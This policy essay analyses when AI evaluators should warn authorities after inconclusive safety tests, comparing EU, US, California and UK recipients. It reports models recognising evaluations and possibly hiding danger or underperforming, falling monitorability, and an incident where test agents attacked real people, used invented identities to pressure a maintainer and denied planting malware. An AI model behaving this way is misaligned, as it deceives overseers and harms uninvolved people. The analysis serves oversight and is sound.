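- H be the harm to expect if the danger is real and nobody acts;
- C be the cost of the warning.

Without a warning, the expected loss is p × H. With one, it is p × (1 − h) × H + C, because the warning sometimes fails and has a cost either way. The second figure is smaller when:

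p × h × H > C

The evaluator should warn if the probability of danger, multiplied by the harm and by the chance that a warning helps, exceeds the downside of warning. The estimate of harm should account for the chance that nobody ever uses the dangerous capability, so it should be lower than the worst case.

Suppose the danger, if real, would cause $1 billion in expected harm, with deaths converted to dollars, and a confidential notice to an authority has a 10% chance of preventing it. The notice costs $500,000, mostly in staff time at the authority and the developer. The evaluator should send it if the chance of danger is above 0.5%. The table starts from the 1.4% chance of danger that remains after the weaker tests and changes one input at a time.

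| Change to the example | Expected harm prevented | Warn? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1.4 million | Yes |
| Better tests leave a 0.2% chance of danger | $0.2 million | No |
| The refusal counts as evidence, giving 2.8% | $2.8 million | Yes |
| The chance before testing is 0.5%, not 2% | $0.35 million | No |
| The notice has a 2% chance of helping | $0.28 million | No |
| The expected harm is $100 million | $0.14 million | No |
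| The expected harm is $10 billion | $14 million | Yes |
| A public alarm replaces the notice and costs $20 million | $1.4 million | No |

Five of the seven changes reverse the answer, and all of them are within the range of reasonable disagreement. The rule is therefore not much use for calculating the answer in a single case. It is more useful for showing what people disagree about when they argue over a warning, and why a doubt that justifies a confidential notice may not justify a public alarm.

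### The cost of false alarms

The rule gives strange results when the possible harm is very large. If the expected harm were $1 trillion, which isn't absurd for a pandemic, the evaluator would have to send a notice whenever the chance of danger exceeded 0.0005%. Hardly any evaluation could show that the risk is that low, so evaluators would have to warn about almost every model.

But each warning also leaves less attention for the others. Suppose an authority can properly investigate ten notices a year. If it receives ten, each might have a 10% chance of helping. If it receives 100 and can't tell which are serious, that chance falls to about 1%. In the $1 billion example, the threshold for sending a notice rises from 0.5% to 5%, so a 2.8% chance of danger no longer justifies one. The authority would do better to investigate the most worrying notices first, but it can rank them only if evaluators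 describe their doubts precisely.

Most justified warnings would still concern harmless models, about 97 in 100 at 2.8%. If each warning led the authority to ask for test results that the developer could send within two days, those 97 would do little damage. If each delayed a release by a month, people would repeatedly have to wait for useful models, perhaps including some for medicine or security, and developers would have good reason to complain.

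If the 100 warnings said "this model may be dangerous," evaluators would seem wrong about 97 times, but "we could not check this" would be accurate in all of them. Better access would also reduce false alarms. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with more time and context are less likely to overestimate what a model can do.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another version two days later. In preliminary tests, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time to develop.

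Anthropic's system card for the model, which describes its abilities and risks, included a statement that Apollo Research co-wrote. The statement ended by saying that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. This was a good way to report the result, because nobody could honestly cite the testing as a clean outside evaluation.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary, criticizes Anthropic for presenting the result as a procedural footnote when it should have been "a flashing alarm". The result does seem alarming as evidence about the state of testing, but not about the model. If a test had no chance of catching a problem, a 2% chance of danger before the test would still be 2% afterwards. Apollo Research therefore had no new reason to think that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. But if a leading evaluator couldn't test a model's alignment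 in the time available, other evaluators would probably have the same difficulty, including with later models.

Anthropic was going to publish the statement anyway, so a special notice to an authority would probably have added little except time. The statement appeared when Anthropic released the model, too late for anyone outside the company to question the decision.

UK AISI spent three working days testing an early version of Opus 4.6 for sabotage of AI safety research and found none. It warned that the model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident it would not be caught. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions in these tests, whereas Apollo Research reported that it did so often. The two teams used different tests, which may heavily affect how often a model mentions being evaluated.

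### Evaluation awareness and what it does to the estimate

The low figure was not reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When UK AISI asked directly, Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising evaluations. Anthropic also found high rates of evaluation awareness in the model's internal states that did not appear in its text.

UK AISI returned to the subject on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits, a judge model linked signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice the model made, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*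 (2026).

| What the testers measured | Newer model | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the evaluation (UK AISI sabotage tests) | Opus 4.6: 2.3% | Sonnet 4.5: 11.4%; Opus 4.5: 11.0% |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation, when asked | Opus 4.6: 45.5% | Sonnet 4.5: 15%; Opus 4.5: 12.5% |
| Picks the evaluation out of two conversations, when asked | Opus 4.6: 80% | Sonnet 4.5: 62%; Opus 4.5: 72% |
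| Considers whether it is in an evaluation (one UK AISI test) | Mythos 5.2: 96% | No comparable figure |
| Lets test awareness shape a choice (Anthropic audits) | Mythos 5.2: 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

The 2.3% and 96% figures come from different tests and measures, so the rise between them shouldn't be read as a trend. The 96% also doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved better than it otherwise would have in 96% of episodes. Evaluators most need to know how often a dangerous model would recognise the test and hide the danger. If it would do so half the time, tests that normally catch 90% of dangers would catch only 45%, and a clean result would leave about a 1.1% chance of danger instead of 0.2%. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

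Tests of Opus 4.6 give some evidence of how much evaluation awareness matters. When Anthropic suppressed one of the model's internal signals of test awareness, misaligned behaviour rose moderately in automated audits, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. In three tests of more extreme misbehaviour, such as blackmail, the rates stayed near zero. A similar intervention had no significant effect on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its knowledge of biology. However, Anthropic thinks its main check for deliberate underperformance could easily miss a sufficiently subtle case. Evaluation awareness is therefore probably a smaller problem in the ten-day case than the model's ordinary refusals, but it would be central if the evaluator were testing for loss of control.

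Bad behaviour in a test is much more informative than good behaviour. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. An evaluator that sees similar behaviour no longer has an inconclusive result and should raise it without waiting for further tests.

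The value of particular kinds of access can also change. UK AISI found that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. The more a model can do this, the less an evaluator learns from its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. A law that lists the access evaluators need would therefore have to be easy to update.

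### Comparing the possible triggers

Like the duty to notify, any duty to warn should depend on facts that both sides can check, not on an evaluator's private estimate of p.

| Trigger | What it changes in the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refused access | Tests catch less; may also suggest something to hide | Developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse |
| Too little time | Tests catch less | Applies to a great many evaluations |
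| Nearness to a danger threshold | The chance of danger is higher before testing | The developer usually sets and measures the threshold |
| Imminent release or internal use | Harm may come sooner, and there is less time to help | Applies to safe models as well |

A developer's refusal to give evaluators access is probably the best single trigger for a warning. Suppose evaluators tested 10,000 models, 200 of them dangerous. Developers of harmless models refuse access 20% of the time, and developers of dangerous ones refuse 40% of the time. As before, the tests catch 90% of dangerous models when evaluators have access and 30% when they don't.

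| | Access given | Access refused |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models the tests catch | 108 | 24 |
| Dangerous models the tests miss | 12 | 56 |
| Harmless models | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 0.15% | 2.8% |

If evaluators warned after every clean result, they would send 9,868 warnings, 68 of them about dangerous models. If they warned only when the developer had refused them access, they would send 2,016, 56 of them about dangerous models. They would send about a fifth as many warnings but still cover more than four-fifths of the dangerous models that the tests missed. The advantage would shrink if refusals had less effect on the quality of the tests. Evaluators could also abuse this trigger by making unreasonable requests, so it should count only refusals of access that developers commonly grant.

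Lack of time is easy to prove but doesn't separate worrying cases from ordinary ones. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, far fewer than the 20 business days the EU Code gives as an example. If a short test were enough to trigger a warning, most warnings the authority received would only show that evaluations are routinely rushed. A short deadline is more worrying when the developer has also refused access or rejected a reasonable request for an extension.

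The starting estimate of risk should be higher when a model is near a danger threshold. Developers look for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and hope that the gap gives them time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between two tests, or that the dangerous capability may appear at the same time as its precursor. An evaluator should therefore not treat a low score on precursors as proof that the danger is far away.

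Thresholds also become less useful when models exceed them. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* cites an experiment in which Opus 4.6 sped up a task 427-fold, against a threshold of 100. Anthropic then had to rely mainly on a small staff survey and qualitative impressions to judge the model's autonomy. An inconclusive outside test deserves more attention in such cases because the developer's own tests no longer give a clear answer either.

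The planned release date is a good guide to urgency when the danger is misuse by the public. For loss of control, a warning timed to the release can come much too late, because risks are now emerging earlier, during development, as UK AISI observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). A duty that covers loss of control should therefore apply before a developer gives its own staff or agents wide use of a model, even if the developer never plans to release it.

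An evaluator should have to warn when four conditions hold at once: the possible harm is catastrophic, nobody has shown that the model is well below the danger threshold, the developer has refused access that is commonly granted and offered no adequate substitute, and the release or internal use will begin before anyone can gather the missing evidence.

### When to warn in the ten-day case

The ten-day case meets these conditions unless the developer can show that the model is well below the danger threshold, for instance because it is only slightly more capable than an earlier model that passed thorough biological tests. It is harder to decide when the evaluator should warn.

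Warning before testing is finished seems better than waiting. Before any testing, the refusal alone raises the chance of danger from 2% to about 3.9%, and ten days of weak tests with a clean result lower it only to 2.8%. A warning also becomes less useful as the release approaches, because there is less time to act on it. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of helping on the third day but only a 3% chance just before the release. The chance of danger needed to justify it then rises from 0.5% to about 1.7%. A late warning would still be justified at 2.8%, which counts the refusal as evidence of danger, but not at 1.4%, the estimate from the tests alone.

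The evaluator should therefore raise the problem as soon as the developer refuses access, and say that it hasn't found any danger. Whether the evaluator goes first to the developer's board or to an authority depends on how quickly each can act. If the developer then provides convincing transcripts from its own tests, the chance of danger might fall to about 0.2%, which is too low to justify a notice in this example.

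## Who can act on a warning

An authority can use a warning only if it has staff who understand it, a safe way to receive the details, and the power to act before the release. None of the obvious recipients clearly has all three. The EU has the best legal powers but may be slow. The US government has acted quickly, but under rules it has not published. The UK's institute has the technical skill but can't compel a developer to do anything.

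| Recipient | Legal powers | Technical expertise | Secure channel | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, test models and have them restricted or withdrawn | Own staff and a panel of independent scientists | Anonymous two-way inbox | Confirms receipt in 7 days; feedback normally within 3 months |
| CAISI (US) | None of its own, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which controls exports | Tests advanced models itself | Depends on existing contacts | Unpredictable; the department has acted fast once |
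| California's Office of Emergency Services | No clear power to make a developer change course | Still building it | No guarantee of confidentiality for outside reports | Need not review reports from the public |
| California's Attorney General | Can sue over violations of SB 53 | Announced that it was hiring an AI expert | Hotline, without guaranteed anonymity | Refers calls to other authorities |
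| UK AISI | None; tests models by agreement | Strong; tests models with some safety filters off | Depends on existing contacts | Has tested a model in three working days |

### Whether insiders trust governments to understand

People who work at AI companies seem to doubt that governments would know how to respond to a warning. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite a survey of insiders by AIWI, the non-profit Koch founded. Every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

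Ganz and Koch don't give the survey's sample size, which matters a lot because the result was unanimous. If ten randomly chosen insiders answered, about a quarter of all insiders could still have some confidence in government. If 100 answered, the figure would be about 3%. The sample was probably not random, since people who answer a whistleblower charity's survey may be more distrustful than their colleagues. The survey also dates from 2025, before the AI Office opened its reporting channel.

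In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Koch gives a plausible reason for the distrust. He says insiders expect someone to act if a company is plainly breaking the law, but have little faith in regulators when a problem is ambiguous. He imagines a researcher who studies the internal workings of models and has to describe to an attorney general something they saw but can't explain. An inconclusive evaluation is ambiguous in the same way. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, says about half the respondents also doubted they could judge whether something was seriously concerning.

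Labenz faced this problem himself when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, before its release, and became worried that the company's safety measures were falling behind its models. He didn't think of going to a regulator at first, and says he wouldn't have gone anyway, because he couldn't see whom to approach or how they would understand the problem. He went to OpenAI's board instead. The board member he spoke to was confident of getting access to GPT-4, which suggests that this person had not yet used it, despite having authority over the company.

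National security specialists have similar doubts about the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 of them between late April and mid-July 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that one key finding was that the government cannot verify leading AI companies' claims. Respondents also worried that the government relies so heavily on the industry's expertise that companies could capture their regulators. The survey measures opinion, however, and probably few respondents have seen an authority handle an evaluator's warning.

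### The EU AI Office

Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act set out what the AI Office and the rest of the Commission can do about a model that worries them:

- Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying with the Act.
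- Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model, or have independent experts test it, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and even its source code, but must first consult the member states' representatives on the European AI Board.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

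Since enforcement began in August 2026, a developer that refuses has faced a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 91 is the most useful of these for an inconclusive evaluation. The scientific panel needs a concrete risk before it can send an alert, and being unable to check for one is rarely enough. To make a request under Article 91, the Commission needs only a question about compliance, such as whether the developer has adequately tested the model for biological risk. It could then ask for the developer's own test results, which might answer the question.

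It is less clear how far these powers apply before a release, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The European Commission's complaints channel for companies that build products on other developers' models also covers only models already on the EU market. A developer that has signed the Code has promised to assess its models before release, so the AI Office could reasonably ask how the assessment is going. If the developer declined to answer, the Office might not be able to require an answer until the model was released.

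The AI Office has the best secure channel of the candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes it as an anonymous inbox that also takes supporting documents. Besides reports of breaches, the Commission welcomes information on any other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). An evaluator's researcher could therefore use the channel without being sure that the developer had broken a rule, although the legal protection for doing so would be weaker.

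Three staff members receive all the reports. This helps keep the reports confidential, but could cause delays if several evaluators wrote in the same week. The deadlines match those in the EU whistleblower directive, with seven days to confirm receipt and normally three months to give feedback. AIWI thought the Office still had to prove it could enforce the rules.

### Washington and the June withdrawal

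In the United States, CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the most relevant skills of any authority. It tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which controls exports.

On 12 June 2026, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order issued in June had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes both restrictions and concludes that the result works as a licensing system anyway.

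The withdrawal shows that a government can take a model off the market without waiting for a new AI law. The government may act on an evaluator's warning in time, but nobody outside the government knows what evidence it needs, whether the developer can respond first, or how a model gets back on the market. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on the testing framework, according to The Information.

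Whether a notice is worth sending depends partly on how the government would respond. In the earlier $1 billion example, a $500,000 notice with a 10% chance of helping was worth sending if the chance of danger was above 0.5%. Suppose the notice also has a 5% chance of causing a needless withdrawal that costs $100 million. This adds $5 million to the expected cost and raises the threshold to 5.5%. If the government's powers also raise the chance of preventing the harm to 50%, the threshold falls to 1.1%. An evaluator who put the danger at 2.8% would send the notice if the threshold were 1.1%, but not if it were 5.5%. These numbers are invented, but the evaluator can't replace them with good estimates while the government keeps its criteria secret.

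Published criteria would help developers and evaluators, and the government could publish them without revealing any intelligence. It could say that it will normally respond to a notice about missing evidence by first requesting that evidence, and that it will consider a withdrawal only if it finds signs of danger or the developer refuses to cooperate.

### California's two offices

California is building up its expertise, but its powers are poorly suited to acting on inconclusive evaluations. LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but a fine after the release would come too late to act on an earlier warning.

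SB 53 also doesn't guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to people who contact either office from outside, so an evaluator would be wise to leave out anything an attacker could use.

Staffing may be the easiest of these problems to solve. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* describes how to sort incident information as one of the state's important early choices. The same staff could sort evaluators' warnings if the legislature let the office act on them. Ganz and Koch also think the office could use SB 53 to give developers detailed requirements for their risk assessments. It could then ask developers to list what they had refused to give outside evaluators, so the state would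 learn of refusals without relying on a whistleblower.

### What the UK institute did when its own test went wrong

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release, but developers trust it with access that many evaluators don't get, including to models with some safety filters switched off. In July 2026 it handled a serious incident of its own, and its response gives some evidence of how quickly a technically skilled authority can act.

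AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

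The institute told people in this order:

- On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began checking within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, it had stopped every run and isolated the machines.
- Later that day, the institute cut off its own users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities, as Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports.
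- Before publishing, it told GitHub, the platform where the code was hosted. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. The institute also contacted other affected parties. Its public summary gives no dates for these notices.
- On 4 August, a week after the discovery, it published its account. One of the developers said the same day that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

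The institute responded well. On the first day it told the authority that could help with a cyberattack, and within a week it told the public. It also planned an independent review by METR, which was sensible because the institute was investigating itself.

The same incident shows how late a well-run organisation can notice a problem. The agents' activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring because the institute had no system for watching the test as it ran. A diagram from the technical report, reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), shows that while the agent was still active, an outsider publicly warned that the code contained malware, and the agent denied it. The outsider had discovered the attack but couldn't have known that it came from a British government test, or whom to call.

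Developers can be much slower to notice. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for similar incidents and reported three on 30 July. In August, it found a fourth, dating from January, because it was gathering further transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. No authority could have acted on that incident during those seven months, since the developer itself didn't know about it.

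An evaluator might also ask whether the institute can keep secrets. Willison was surprised that it had given agents access to the open internet. However, the agents ran on machines isolated from the rest of its systems, and none tried to break out, so the incident is not evidence that confidential reports were at risk. The institute now plans to tighten controls on internet access and to use monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It should in any case keep evaluators' reports on biological weapons on machines isolated from any that run agents.

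The comparison with an inconclusive evaluation is limited. The institute had transcripts of an attack, so it didn't have to persuade anyone that something was wrong, and it could stop the danger by switching off its own machines. If an evaluator told the institute only that nobody had properly tested another company's model, it would have to ask the developer for help.

### The cryptography disclosure and the choice of governments

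Developers can also tell a government before the public, as in a more recent case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

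By then the government had begun to act. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). People who needed to prepare could start before most potential attackers knew the weaknesses existed.

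This sequence worked because the NSA has some of the world's best cryptographers and the networks could switch to a safer standard. A warning about an unfinished biological test has neither advantage. The authority can't confirm the danger by checking a proof, and the obvious remedy is to ask the developer for more evidence.

Telling one government first also gives that government influence over what happens next. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause. The request may have been reasonable, but the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so other governments have some reason to wonder whether it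 would always share what it learned.

An evaluator could avoid this dependence by telling several governments at once. If each of three authorities had an independent 10% chance of preventing the harm and an independent 5% chance of leaking the warning, telling all three instead of one would raise the chance of prevention from 10% to about 27% and the chance of a leak from 5% to about 14%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since all three would be asking the same developer for the same evidence. They might also make conflicting demands.

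How much harm a leak does depends on what the evaluator sends. A working method for breaking encryption could do enormous damage if it leaked, while news that the developer refused to provide a version of the model without refusal training would mostly embarrass the developer. The evaluator can therefore send the same short notice to every relevant authority and give the sensitive details only to the one best placed to use them. Each notice should name all the recipients so that they can coordinate. An American evaluator should take legal advice before sending technical details about weapons to anyone abroad.

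This argument is stronger for an inconclusive result than for a confirmed danger, because the short notice of an inconclusive result contains nearly everything the authorities need. When a danger is confirmed, they mainly need the details, so the evaluator should normally begin with one government that can verify them and let it brief its allies.

### When to go public first

Alarming the public before telling an authority is usually a mistake, because even a careful message is hard to control. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the cryptography announcement, although according to the Financial Times the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

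Going public first is defensible if people could protect themselves immediately and an authority could not reach them in time. If the maintainer in the UK incident had accepted the malicious code and thousands of people had been downloading it, the institute would have been right to tell them at once to stop, even before it had finished briefing other parts of government. Since the attack failed, it made more sense to contact the people involved directly and publish a week later.

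Speaking publicly can also be defended if the responsible authorities have ignored a serious warning, or if the evaluator has good evidence that those authorities are helping to hide the danger. Koch points out that EU law allows for both situations, while American law offers almost no protection. An American evaluator can still be justified in speaking publicly if every authority has failed to respond and people are about to die, though the legal risk would be considerable.

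Neither the public's need to protect itself nor a suspected cover-up justifies a public warning after an inconclusive test for biological weapons. The public can't do much to protect itself against a pandemic that may never come, and if an office promises a reply within a week, a few days of silence are not evidence of a cover-up. The evaluator may still publish a plain account of the access it had to the model.

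### Recipients for the ten-day evaluation

In the EU, the evaluator should write to the AI Office on 5 March, when it informs the developer's board committee, instead of waiting until Tuesday 16 March, when its report goes out under the ladder of steps. If it waited and the Office took its full seven days to confirm receipt, the confirmation would arrive on 23 March, the day after the release. The evaluator should describe the refusals and suggest that the Office request the developer's own biological test results. Writing earlier leaves the developer less time to resolve the matter privately, but the developer already had a chance to do so when the senior safety employee received the first complaint.

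In the United States, CAISI is the best choice to receive a warning. The voluntary framework allows the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the evaluator starts three weeks before release, so if the developer takes part, the government may already have had access to the model for more than a week. CAISI could then check whether its own tests cover the gap. Because the response is so hard to predict, the evaluator should state in the first paragraph of its notice that it has found no sign of danger and is asking for a specific missing test rather than a withdrawal. If the evaluator's contract forbids such a notice, the evaluator would need the developer's consent to send it.

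California's two offices can do little with this notice before the release, because no incident has occurred and the developer has probably not yet published anything misleading about the evaluation.

In the UK, the evaluator should go to UK AISI. The institute can't delay the release, but it may be able to run part of the missing test. It has tested a model for sabotage in three working days, which is about as long as the ladder would leave it. If the evaluator wrote on 5 March, the institute would have ten working days. The institute would need to check what the developer had given it, because a model with its external filters switched off may still refuse dangerous requests. If the developer refused the institute as well, the institute could tell ministers and CAISI, which has tested models with it before. If the model is also due for release in the EU, the evaluator should send the same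 short notice to the AI Office, the only one of the three bodies with a published legal power to demand the answer.

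## Incentives against escalation

An evaluator that knows which authority to contact may still decide not to escalate, because it can lose access, money and goodwill by doing so. This affects conscientious evaluators too, since without access they can't look for dangers in later models. A duty to escalate would make silence harder to justify. But if developers can choose their evaluators freely, or do without them, a duty could also leave evaluators with less access.

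### Access and money

Even an evaluator that cares only about public safety has a reason to keep quiet about its concerns, because the developer could cut off its access to unreleased models. An evaluator can look for another funder, but it can't get those models from anyone else.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2.8% chance that a model is dangerous and a 10% chance that a warning would prevent the harm. The warning then prevents 0.0028 disasters on average. Suppose the evaluator also expects to test the developer's next five models, each with a 2% chance of being dangerous, and that it would catch 30% of the dangers in time for the developer to fix them. Keeping its access then prevents 0.03 disasters on average. How much the public loses if the developer excludes this evaluator depends on who replaces it:

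| Who tests the next five models instead | Average number of disasters that exclusion allows | Chance of exclusion above which silence seems better |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.03 | About 9% |
| An evaluator that catches 20% of dangers | 0.01 | 28% |
| An equally good evaluator | 0 | None |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can influence an evaluator without making a threat. The reasoning is also seriously flawed because it applies just as well to every later model, so an evaluator that accepts it might never escalate anything. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, cannot deal with developers using future access to influence evaluators.

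Payment creates a simpler pressure, because a paid evaluator loses income if the developer doesn't hire it again. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture to evaluate it, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

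Refusing fees reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. METR relies on donations, but developers have also given it free access to their models. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and no funder may have editorial control. Still, these donors work at companies Transluce might have to criticise, and some could stop giving after a harsh report.

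### Colleagues and future employers

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how staff move between AI companies, charities and the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman also finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies fund the charities that support evaluators, and asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement in the oil industry. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes AI risk seriously. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to the movement.

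These ties have an advantage, because someone who has worked at a developer knows where to look for problems. The prospect of a future job there is harder to defend. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who is offered a job by the developer mid-evaluation, at four times his current salary, and writes a favourable report. AEF-1's employment check would not detect the offer, recent employment or past consulting.

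After an inconclusive evaluation, a researcher who is discussing a job with the developer could favor it without lying. "We found no evidence of serious help" is true, and the developer will like it better than "we could not rule out serious help". Requiring evaluators to disclose job talks and stop working on the evaluation while the talks last would be a small burden. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a related rule for auditors of listed companies. If someone who worked on the audit becomes one of the client's top finance executives, the audit firm cannot audit that client for a year.

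### Lawsuits, false alarms and lenient competitors

An evaluator that breaks a confidentiality clause risks a lawsuit. Even if it would probably win, a small non-profit may not be able to afford the lawyers, and the case could distract its staff for months. The staff can't count on whistleblower law, because American protections mostly bind their own employer, not the developer.

A false alarm can also damage an evaluator's reputation, whereas silence rarely does. If the evaluator warns an authority about a model that turns out to be harmless, everyone can see who raised the alarm. If it says nothing and the model turns out to be dangerous, most of the blame will fall on the developer, and the evaluator can truthfully say that its tests found nothing. This discourages warnings especially after an inconclusive result, because even justified warnings would mostly be about models that turn out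 to be harmless. An evaluator can largely avoid this problem by reporting only what it could not check.

Competition makes these problems worse. Suppose two evaluators are equally skilled, but one notifies an authority whenever a developer refuses important access and the other does so only when it finds a danger. A developer that wants a quiet release will hire the second. The first must then become more lenient or lose work, even if nobody at either organisation has bad intentions. Developers do have some reason to choose a strict evaluator, because its favourable reports are more convincing. Anthropic may have had this in mind when it chose METR. But the benefit is small if customers and regulators can't tell strict evaluators from lenient ones.

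### METR's warning about its own role

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR warned people not to assume that it officially oversaw the leading AI companies and would speak up if something really concerning happened. It wrote that it had not intended to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on those models consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found.

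This statement was unusually honest for an organisation to make about itself. It was also useful, because legislators or journalists may ask fewer questions if they believe an evaluator is watching on their behalf.

METR's position has improved since then, as it can now disclose that a developer redacted its findings and whether the redactions mattered. But it does not have to disclose this, and the access it could lose by doing so is now much more valuable.

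### The models the UK institute did not get

Government institutes can lose access too. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first submitting it to the UK's testing body, UK AISI. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

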